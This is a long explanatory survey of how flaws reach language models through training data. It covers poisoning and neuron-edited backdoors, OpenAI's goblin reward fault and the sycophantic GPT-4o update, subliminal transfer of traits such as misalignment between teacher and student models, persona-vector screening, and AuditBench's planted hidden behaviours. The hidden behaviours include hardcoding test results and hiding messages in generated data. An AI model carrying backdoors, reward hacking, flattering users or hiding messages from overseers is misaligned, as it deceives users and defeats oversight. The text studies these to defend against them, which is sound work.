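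If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker posts 2,500 documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used. A filter that removes 90% of them leaves 250, which is still enough for the attack to work, while one that removes 99% leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed.

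The patterns that make poisoned data work may also help filters find it. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that poison works only if it changes what the model learns, which requires many poisoned examples to share at least one pattern. The pattern's influence is the fraction of poisoned examples that contain it, multiplied by those examples' average effect on training. An attacker who makes the pattern rarer to hide it therefore needs each example to have a stronger effect, which could also make it easier to detect. But ordinary prose can carry the pattern, as it did in the strongest attacks by Hu and colleagues, and a filter that searches for odd strings or suspicious conversations may then miss it.

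### Checking where data and checkpoints came from

Any dataset or checkpoint that a developer downloads could be poisoned. *Trained to betray*, published in November 2026 by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out that an attacker could also contribute a few examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. Developers may then trust the new examples because of the dataset's reputation.

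An attacker may poison a checkpoint by editing its neurons directly instead of poisoning its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent model a backdoor. Even a complete and accurate record of the training data would not reveal this. The researchers found that agents built on leading models could detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights.

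*AI Integrity* recommends that developers sign checkpoints and verify where they came from at each stage of development. After each stage, the developer computes a hash of the weights and signs it with a private key. Before the next stage, a program recomputes the hash and checks it against the signed one. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check detects if an attacker has swapped in another model or edited a few neurons between stages.

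Signing a model doesn't catch poison that was already there. If the poison entered during pretraining, every later check only confirms that the model is the same poisoned one the developer signed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes this point about signatures, hashes, descriptions of models and datasets, and histories of how a model was made. These records make the supply chain more transparent but don't establish that a model behaves safely.

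These records are still useful after someone notices a problem. If the phone company had recorded the source of each conversation, it could remove everything that came from the public collection, train the model again, and compare the two models to see whether the collection caused the praise. Without the records, it would have to search thousands of friendly conversations for the ones planted to cause the praise.

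A company that downloads a checkpoint may have no records of how it was trained, so it has to examine the weights or the model's behaviour. Microsoft developed a scanner for this in February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner relies partly on the fact that backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned training data, sometimes including the cue that sets off the backdoor. Approximate versions of the cue can also work, so a search doesn't have to find the exact one.

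Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee that its training data is clean. Whatever cue triggers the agent, software around it can block the harmful action or ask a person first. The phone company could require customers to confirm every change of plan on a separate page. This would stop a poisoned assistant from upgrading them without their consent, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from praising a particular handset.

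## How ChatGPT came to mention goblins: a reward fault in a commercial model

A developer can also contaminate its own training data by training a new model on an earlier model's answers. In the best-documented commercial case, ChatGPT increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors from late 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that the company had designed for a different purpose.

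### How OpenAI found the reward

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider this especially alarming at the time.

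Mentions of the creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, and most mentions of "goblin" came from one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, Nerdy, had instructions that told the model to be a playful mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

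Playful instructions explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had added to it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during RL, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

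The comparison can't establish that the reward responded to the word "goblin" itself, because an answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways too. Whether it did may not matter for amplification. If OpenAI's method, like GRPO, gives every token in a rollout equal credit, it would reinforce "goblin" along with the rest of a playful answer. The distinction would matter to a developer who wanted to repair the reward and keep using it.

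OpenAI's investigation found what amplified the creature metaphors, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote them in the first place. OpenAI says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. Its only source may have been the mentions of goblins in ordinary pretraining text.

### Why the goblins left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. During training, it tracked how often the creatures appeared with and without those instructions, and both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the instructions had tripled from 1% to 3%, for example, the rate without them might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03%.

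The odds formula predicts no change where there was no reward. OpenAI's result looks more like a very strong case of the co-influence that Cen and colleagues measured, in which making one answer more likely also makes others more likely. Training seems to have made the word more likely by a similar factor everywhere, without teaching the model to use it only with Nerdy users.

The case prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to run a laboratory test, reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used SFT to teach small models to mention goblins, either with no special instructions or under a distinctive prompt, such as one that assigns a persona. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three such prompts.

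| SFT on goblin answers | Under the distinctive prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no special instructions | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Under the distinctive prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| First without it, then with it | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The middle row is surprising given OpenAI's account, because the habit appeared almost only under the conditions in which the researchers had trained it. The same was true when they used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Only models that had already learned the habit without special instructions went on to mention goblins everywhere.

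ChatGPT's models may have had that kind of history, since they go through many rounds of training and may have mentioned the creatures before the reward was introduced. RL may also spread habits more readily than SFT. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the RL method GRPO to train a model on programming problems with a loophole, always under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model cheated in about 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, one of which told it not to cheat. But an expert programmer is probably closer to a model's usual manner than a nerdy mentor is. Across 120 models trained by SFT, the researchers found that habits generally spread further when the training prompt was close to the default. The two experiments therefore differ in how close their prompts were to the default, as well as in training method.

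Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to stop a habit from spreading to other prompts. While training the model under one prompt, they penalised any change in its answers under another, usually the default prompt. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt mentioned them in 4.5% of answers under other prompts, compared with 39.4% without it. In the RL experiment, the penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt, including the training prompt, while keeping most of the improvement in accuracy. Losing the habit under the training prompt is welcome when the habit is cheating, but it could be a problem for a company that wants to keep a nerdy style for users who chose it.

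### From one model's answers to the next model's examples

A reward can affect models that were never trained on it, because developers reuse their models' answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people or existing models write the answers it uses for SFT. OpenAI describes the resulting loop in five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
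3. RL makes the word more common in the rollouts.
4. The developer uses some of these rollouts as SFT examples.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

Further RL on that model starts with more mentions of goblins to reward. This is the same kind of contamination as the teacher model's cheats in Countdown-Code, except that here the contaminated training data comes from the developer's own models.

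Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of a model's answers, and each model's RL triples the odds. If every new model started from clean examples, each would reach about 0.3%. If SFT instead passes on the previous model's rate in full, the third model reaches about 2.6%. At the β of 0.2 used earlier, tripling the odds requires an advantage of only 0.22 points, so a bias that looks minor in one training run can matter after several.

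Reusing a model's answers as training data can also remove the context that made a habit acceptable. If a developer stores an answer without the Nerdy instructions that produced it, the next model is trained on what looks like an ordinary reply that mentions a goblin. OpenAI doesn't describe how it stored its rollouts, so this is only one possible way the habit spread.

The evidence for the loop is good but incomplete. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also appeared suspiciously often, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. But OpenAI has not reported training a second GPT-5.5 without these examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

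### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples containing creature words, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had outside its Nerdy answers.

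Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mention of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted part of Codex's code on GitHub, a few days before the company explained the goblins.

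An instruction like this hides a habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the ban, for people who want it to mention the creatures. An instruction may fail to suppress a stronger habit. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests and then told it in the prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26%, whereas the original model accepted none.

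### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had dealt with a more worrying reward fault a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

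According to this first account, the problem came from giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the first account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed, comparing the latter to a good report on a service outage.

In the longer account, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for the reward weights.

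Simple addition explains how harmless changes could combine this way. Imagine a customer of the phone company who wrongly believes that the cheap plan doesn't work outside the city. The company's main score takes 0.3 points off a reply that agrees with this, compared with one that corrects it. Two new signals, both based on how pleased customers seem, each add 0.2 points for agreeing:

difference with one new signal = −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1

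difference with both = −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.1

At a β of 0.2, RL multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 0.6 with either signal alone but by about 1.6 with both, so someone who tested the signals separately would have approved each one.

OpenAI had several checks before release, and describes why they did not stop the update:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | No test used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
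| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements said too little about sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy as something to look for |

The user trial was a poor check on a reward based on user approval, because both measured whether people liked the answers. The filter in Countdown-Code had the same weakness. Only the expert testers gave an independent warning, and OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

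OpenAI quickly withdrew the faulty version. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because that version was still available and the fault was only days old. OpenAI didn't find the cause of the goblin mentions until months after they were first noticed, and by then the habit was in the next model's training data.

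OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.

### How serious these faults were

In both cases, OpenAI added a reward for a sensible purpose and misjudged what else it would encourage, with no sign of malice. The mentions of goblins irritated some people and appeared in unsuitable places, but they did no serious harm. The GPT-4o update could have done more damage, particularly to people in distress, but OpenAI's accounts don't include how many people it harmed, if any.

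A harmful habit could spread the way the goblin mentions did. A reward restricted to one personality changed the model's answers outside that personality too, OpenAI found the cause only after release, and reused answers brought the habit into a later model's data. A harmful habit would spread less easily, since developers search harder for dangerous behaviour than for odd metaphors and train their models against it. All the evidence about what caused the goblin mentions comes from OpenAI's internal data, which outsiders can't check.

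### Looking for faults before release

OpenAI has since tested a more general check that doesn't require knowing what to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimated how common the known kinds would be after release.

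The researchers found that, before GPT-5.1's release, this would have exposed "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that was new in that model. OpenAI now tests for the behaviour under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and classes it as deceptive. But the forecasts can be far off. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might reduce.

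An auditor looking for misbehaviour would probably have ignored a mention of a goblin. But anyone with the same replies could have compared the new model's vocabulary with the old one's, and might have noticed that "goblin" had become 2.75 times as common.

Developers can also examine the reward before training a model on it. *Where the goblins came from* compares answers that happened to contain a word with answers that didn't. In a more controlled comparison, described in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, while keeping its other important features. Across the features they tested, the models that scored the answers disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. An auditor could run a similar test for goblins by replacing the goblin in a playful answer with a plain phrase and checking whether the score fell.

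Someone still has to think of the feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an attempt to automate that step. It found six suspicious preferences in 50 pairs of answers, including ones for padding and prestigious-sounding language. The search method in *UNMASK* (2026) recovered known biases involving length and formatting without having them specified in advance. On one dataset, however, none of its 95 candidate features held up, and the method couldn't distinguish data with no such bias from data with a bias it couldn't describe.

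Biases in reward models can be hard to remove even after they are found. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A simple correction reduced some of the biases but worked poorly on others.

### Why a word is easier to trace than a slant

OpenAI could count uses of "goblin" with a text search. It used the same search to find which personality used the word, which rewards favoured it, and which SFT examples contained it, all without anyone having to judge whether an answer was good.

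Sycophancy has no such marker, so Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had to create one for *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

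This gap predicted how optimisation would affect sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. A reward could therefore look sound on average while encouraging sycophancy on a third of the questions.

Shapira and colleagues' proof suggests reducing the reward for agreeing with a false belief by just enough that RL no longer makes such agreement more common. That requires a program that can recognise agreement. They point out that neutrality is hard to tell from mild endorsement, because people often imply a view or convey it by selective framing.

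They also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user is an especially risky reward, since it nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

Even a good detector can miss a change that a word count would reveal. Suppose a habit appears in 100 of a million answers from an old model and 275 of a million from a new one, the same relative increase as "goblin" after GPT-5.1. If the habit is using a certain word, a word count would show this difference, which chance would hardly ever produce. If the habit is a slant, and a detector catches 95% of slanted answers but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it would flag about 50,090 answers from the old model and 50,250 from the new one. Two samples from the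 same model would often differ by more than that.

Cleaning the data is harder for the same reason. A developer can delete every example that mentions a goblin, though this also removes some good answers about fantasy novels. The phone company could just as easily delete every conversation that contains a particular sales slogan, but it could not use a word search to find the examples that show a slight tendency to agree with customers who think they need the expensive plan.

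## Subliminal learning: a tendency that passes through filtered data

Even a perfect reader could miss some tendencies in training data, because the text may contain no sign of them. A developer who can't find a slant with a word search might therefore still miss it after having another model read every example and delete anything suspicious. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues trained models on lists of numbers written by a model that favored owls, and the new models came to favor owls too. They call it subliminal learning when a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. They released the work in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

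### Owls in lists of numbers

*AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Brodsky's article for IBM, describes the experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They turned a copy of a model into a teacher, either by fine-tuning it or by telling it in the prompt to love owls. The teacher wrote lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. The researchers discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls.

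With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, a student trained on the teacher's numbers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. The control is needed because training on numbers could by itself change how a model talks about animals. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found no such change in a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, where the original model chose cats in 3.1% of answers and a control student in 2.9%. The student of a teacher that favoured cats chose them in 91.1%.

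The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. Students picked up harmful tendencies as well as harmless ones like a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that when a user complained about a husband, the student recommended murdering him in his sleep. In another test, students learned from a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning, which looked correct and passed the filters. They gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

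Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters let some clues through, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud responds that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. Stronger evidence against Hickok's explanation came from comparing different student models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn from an ordinary clue about owls.

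### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues attribute the failure with Qwen to how a model stores what it learns. A model uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that makes it favor owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can copy those numbers most easily by making some of the same changes.

A model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this could work. Suppose its answer to a number prompt is *u* + *v*, its preference for owls is *u*, and both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. Owl training raises the teacher's *u* by 3 and its *v* by 1, so its number answer becomes 4. The student is then trained to answer 4 as well. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each by 2, which gives the student a preference for owls even though it was trained only on numbers. A model of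 a different design might store its preference for owls in a weight that doesn't affect its number answers, so it could copy the teacher's numbers perfectly without gaining the preference.

The general proof concerns one small training step. Let *d* be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how the model's answers respond to small changes in the weights. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's, then approximately

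change in the teacher's answers = *J* × *d*

student's first step = *η* × *J*ᵀ × *J* × *d*

overlap between that step and *d* = *η* × (length of *J* × *d*)²

where *η* is the size of the step. A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about.

This guarantee applies to the weights as a whole, not to any particular trait. If owl training had raised *u* by 1 and lowered *v* by 3, the teacher's number answer would be −2, and the student would lower both weights by 1. The student would move towards the teacher overall, but its preference for owls would weaken. The proof also covers only one training step, and real training takes many. It makes subliminal learning unsurprising, but it can't be used to predict which traits will pass.

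### How strict the condition is

Subliminal learning now appears possible even when teacher and student come from different base models, although Cloud told Brodsky in 2025 that it occurs only when they share one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose makers had varied one ingredient of pretraining at a time. They trained students on number lists under many settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more than any control student did.

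| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A different starting model therefore greatly weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher had. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. So part of the signal must be how often each number appears, which someone reading a single list could hardly notice.

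### A dispute about low-rank adapters

Many people fine-tune a model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions. The rank limits how many independent directions those additions can take. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect is fragile. They found that it was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt.

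*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison using the best learning rate for each rank. The effect then fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could still pass on the trait, but it needed far more data. Penalties that keep the weights near their starting values made the effect stronger. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to match its numbers than memorising them.

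The results for each setting come from the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would get. But LoRA is cheap and a company like the phone company would usually choose it, and a worst case is relevant when nobody is looking for the trait. Given the results on system prompts, a test under the wrong prompt could miss a trait that customers would see every day.

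### Beyond favourite animals

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a simple trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, a tendency to hack in a task environment and a newly learned ability can also pass subliminally, although the result depends on the exact setup. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may instead pick up a trait close to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues saw this when students whose teachers favoured the wolf chose the wolverine.

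In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) ran the experiment most like ordinary data augmentation. They told a teacher model to love an animal and had it paraphrase existing text without changing the meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases preferred that animal up to 19 percentage points more often, even when the text was about unrelated subjects or expressed dislike of the animal. If the model that made the phone company's transcripts warmer tended to sell aggressively and shared a base model with the assistant, it might have passed on some of that tendency even while rewording only honest conversations.

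A tendency can also reach a model through the scores used in RL, and clean SFT data does not prevent this. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small models to write made-up syllables or numbers, which were scored by a copy of the same model that had been made to prefer one animal. The student received only the judge's scores and none of its writing, yet its preferences moved measurably towards the judge's in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animal and text type. A typical shift was small, changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. In several cases the student's actual answers hardly changed, though judges that favoured traits such as rudeness did affect some students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a judge's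 bias can also pass through just its choice between two answers.

### What each kind of screening can detect

Developers screen training data in several ways, and each detects a different kind of fault.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword or format filter | Listed words and answers in the wrong form | A slant in ordinary words |
| Classifier or model acting as judge | Meaning that a reader could recognise in one example | Patterns spread thinly over many examples |
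| Check of correctness | Wrong results | Bad habits and hidden traits in correct answers |
| Measurement of internal activity | Examples that push the model towards a known trait | Traits that nobody has thought to measure |

Checking for correctness was enough to clean the data in Countdown-Code, but the mathematical reasoning from Cloud's misaligned teacher would probably have passed such a check.

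Judges detect a trait more easily when it leaves some trace in the text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a form of poisoning that survived eleven defences applied to the data, and recommend examining the model as well. Feng, Springer and colleagues write that later work found people and model judges could often recognise the planted preference by reading the poisoned data. The traces may also explain why the poisoning worked across different models, whereas number lists seldom do.

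These checks usually examine a dataset by itself, but its effect can depend on what the developer mixes it with. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of reward hacking, all with an inoculation prompt. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed near the original 7%. When they added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed reward hacking, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%. The rate under the ordinary prompt did not change.

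Their explanation is that the task and the prompt always appeared together in the first model's training data, so either could have accounted for the bad behaviour. The clean examples showed the same task without the behaviour, which made the prompt the likelier cause. Clean examples without the cue therefore helped to create a backdoor, whereas in the earlier odds calculation they made no difference to one. The effect was modest, and Clarke and colleagues built the datasets to show it, but a developer who tests each dataset separately before mixing them would miss it.

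### Persona vectors

A model's internal activity is the set of numbers it calculates at each layer while it processes text. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to this activity can make the model, for example, more cheerful or more likely to refuse. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a teacher to love cats acts much like adding a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of the trait. For four animals, the vector could not change the model's preferences, and the preference did not pass to students either.

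Chen and colleagues had already built a screening method on such directions in 2025, in *Persona Vectors*, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, they have a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. They record its activity during both sets of answers and subtract the averages:

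persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

They can check the result by adding the vector to the model's activity and seeing whether the trait becomes stronger.

To screen training data, they compare each example answer with the answer the model would have given by itself. *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* describes the procedure. The model processes both answers, and the researchers measure how far the difference in activity points along the persona vector:

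score = (activity on the example answer − activity on the model's own answer) measured along the persona vector

The subtraction matters because training mostly teaches a model what it doesn't already do. Suppose an example answer from the phone company scores 5 for pushiness. The example teaches the model little if its own reply would also score 5, but pushes it 4 units towards hard selling if its reply would score 1. A text filter would treat the two cases alike because the example's text is the same in both.

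The method can flag a whole dataset or a single example. Chen and colleagues tried it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It found examples that encouraged malice, sycophancy or making things up, including some that looked harmless to people and had not been flagged by a model judge, as The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* reports. Anthropic released the code, according to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*.

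*DataShield* (2026), a similar screen by another group, scores harmless-looking instruction data against a direction for compliance. Fine-tuning two models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made it much easier to get harmful answers from them, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples kept them safe. *DataShield* also describes an approximation that takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write its own answer to every prompt.

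Chen and colleagues also use the vectors during training. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activity while it learns, then stop once training ends. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, as ZME Science's *Anthropic says it's vaccinating its AI with evil data* explains. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, for example, training on sycophantic examples changes the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting works in much the same way, but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

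These methods require somebody to name the trait first. A thorough search for one vector takes about 13 hours on a single AI chip, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), though a quick preliminary test can rule out many searches. In 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, the model refused to produce examples of the trait, so the researchers could not calculate a vector. Several of these traits were close to harmful behaviour, for which a developer would most want a vector.

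It is uncertain whether persona vectors would catch number lists from an owl-loving teacher. Blank and colleagues found that lists from a cat-loving teacher push a model slightly but consistently towards the cat vector. Suppose the push from each list is a twentieth of the standard deviation between lists. No single list would stand out, but the average of 10,000 would differ from a known clean average by five standard errors. If somebody thought to check the cat vector, a screen might therefore detect a problem with the dataset, but it wouldn't identify which examples to remove.

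In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to identify a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune copies of the same model on each dataset, and compare the changes in the weights. A hidden trait should change the weights by about the same amount across tasks, whereas the changes from learning skills vary with the task. They therefore score each direction in the weights by dividing its average change by the variance of that change. For example, a skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100.

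The method recovered hidden animal preferences without any hint, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. But the method always produces some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to amplify that direction in the model and see what changes. It also requires several training runs for each suspect teacher.

### Choosing a teacher and keeping records

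The simplest precaution when augmenting data with another model is to use a teacher with a different base from the student's. This greatly weakens subliminal transfer but has no effect on the transfer of visible habits, such as the cheats in Countdown-Code, which students copied from an unrelated teacher. It also prevents developers from reusing their own earlier models' answers. A developer who wants a teacher with the same base should test it for unwanted traits before it generates any data, using the instructions it will have when generating that data. The same caution applies to any model that scores or selects answers.

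Data published by strangers is harder to judge. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that somebody could give a model a hidden goal and publish useful training data generated by that model. If someone else fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their model might acquire the goal. At the largest companies, he considers accidents more likely than misuse.

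Records of where data came from should include the teacher's exact version, its base model and its full instructions. A developer who later discovers the problem can put those instructions back into the prompts during training, as a form of inoculation. The developer can also have the same teacher answer the same prompts without the suspect instructions, train a second student on those answers, and compare the two students, as Cloud did with a neutral teacher.

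The records should also cover what data the developer discarded and why. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher model, by choosing which random numbers not to train it on. The result is preliminary, but it means that a model used to filter data could in principle introduce a preference through the examples it selects, even if people wrote all of them.

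A filter that reads only text can't rule out a trait that leaves no readable sign. The phone company could read all 3,000 reworded conversations, confirm every price and find no pushy reply. It would still have to test the assistant it trained to find out whether the rewording model had passed on a tendency toward pushy selling.

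## What audits of finished models can find

OpenAI could trace its model's references to goblins because it had a word to search for. Someone auditing a finished model often has no such clue and may not know whether there is anything to find. To test how well audits work under these conditions, researchers plant tendencies in models, then have someone who doesn't know what they planted audit them.

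### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models of this kind from Llama 3.3 70B. Each one plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours.

| When it appears | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| In most conversations | Flatters the user; tries to make the user emotionally attached; promotes itself |
| More and more as a conversation continues | Becomes peppier; defends the dignity of inanimate objects |
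| On certain subjects | Favours Russia's interests; is sceptical of AI regulation; withholds information that could lead to harm to animals; invents sources about AI safety |
| With certain people | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback; agrees with users who are wrong |
| In certain tasks | Hardcodes the expected test results for impossible programming problems; writes reward rules that a model could exploit; hides messages about AI welfare in training data it generates |

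Some of these behaviors have appeared before. The Countdown-Code models cheated on Python problems by hardcoding test results, and agreeing with mistaken users was part of the problem with the GPT-4o update.

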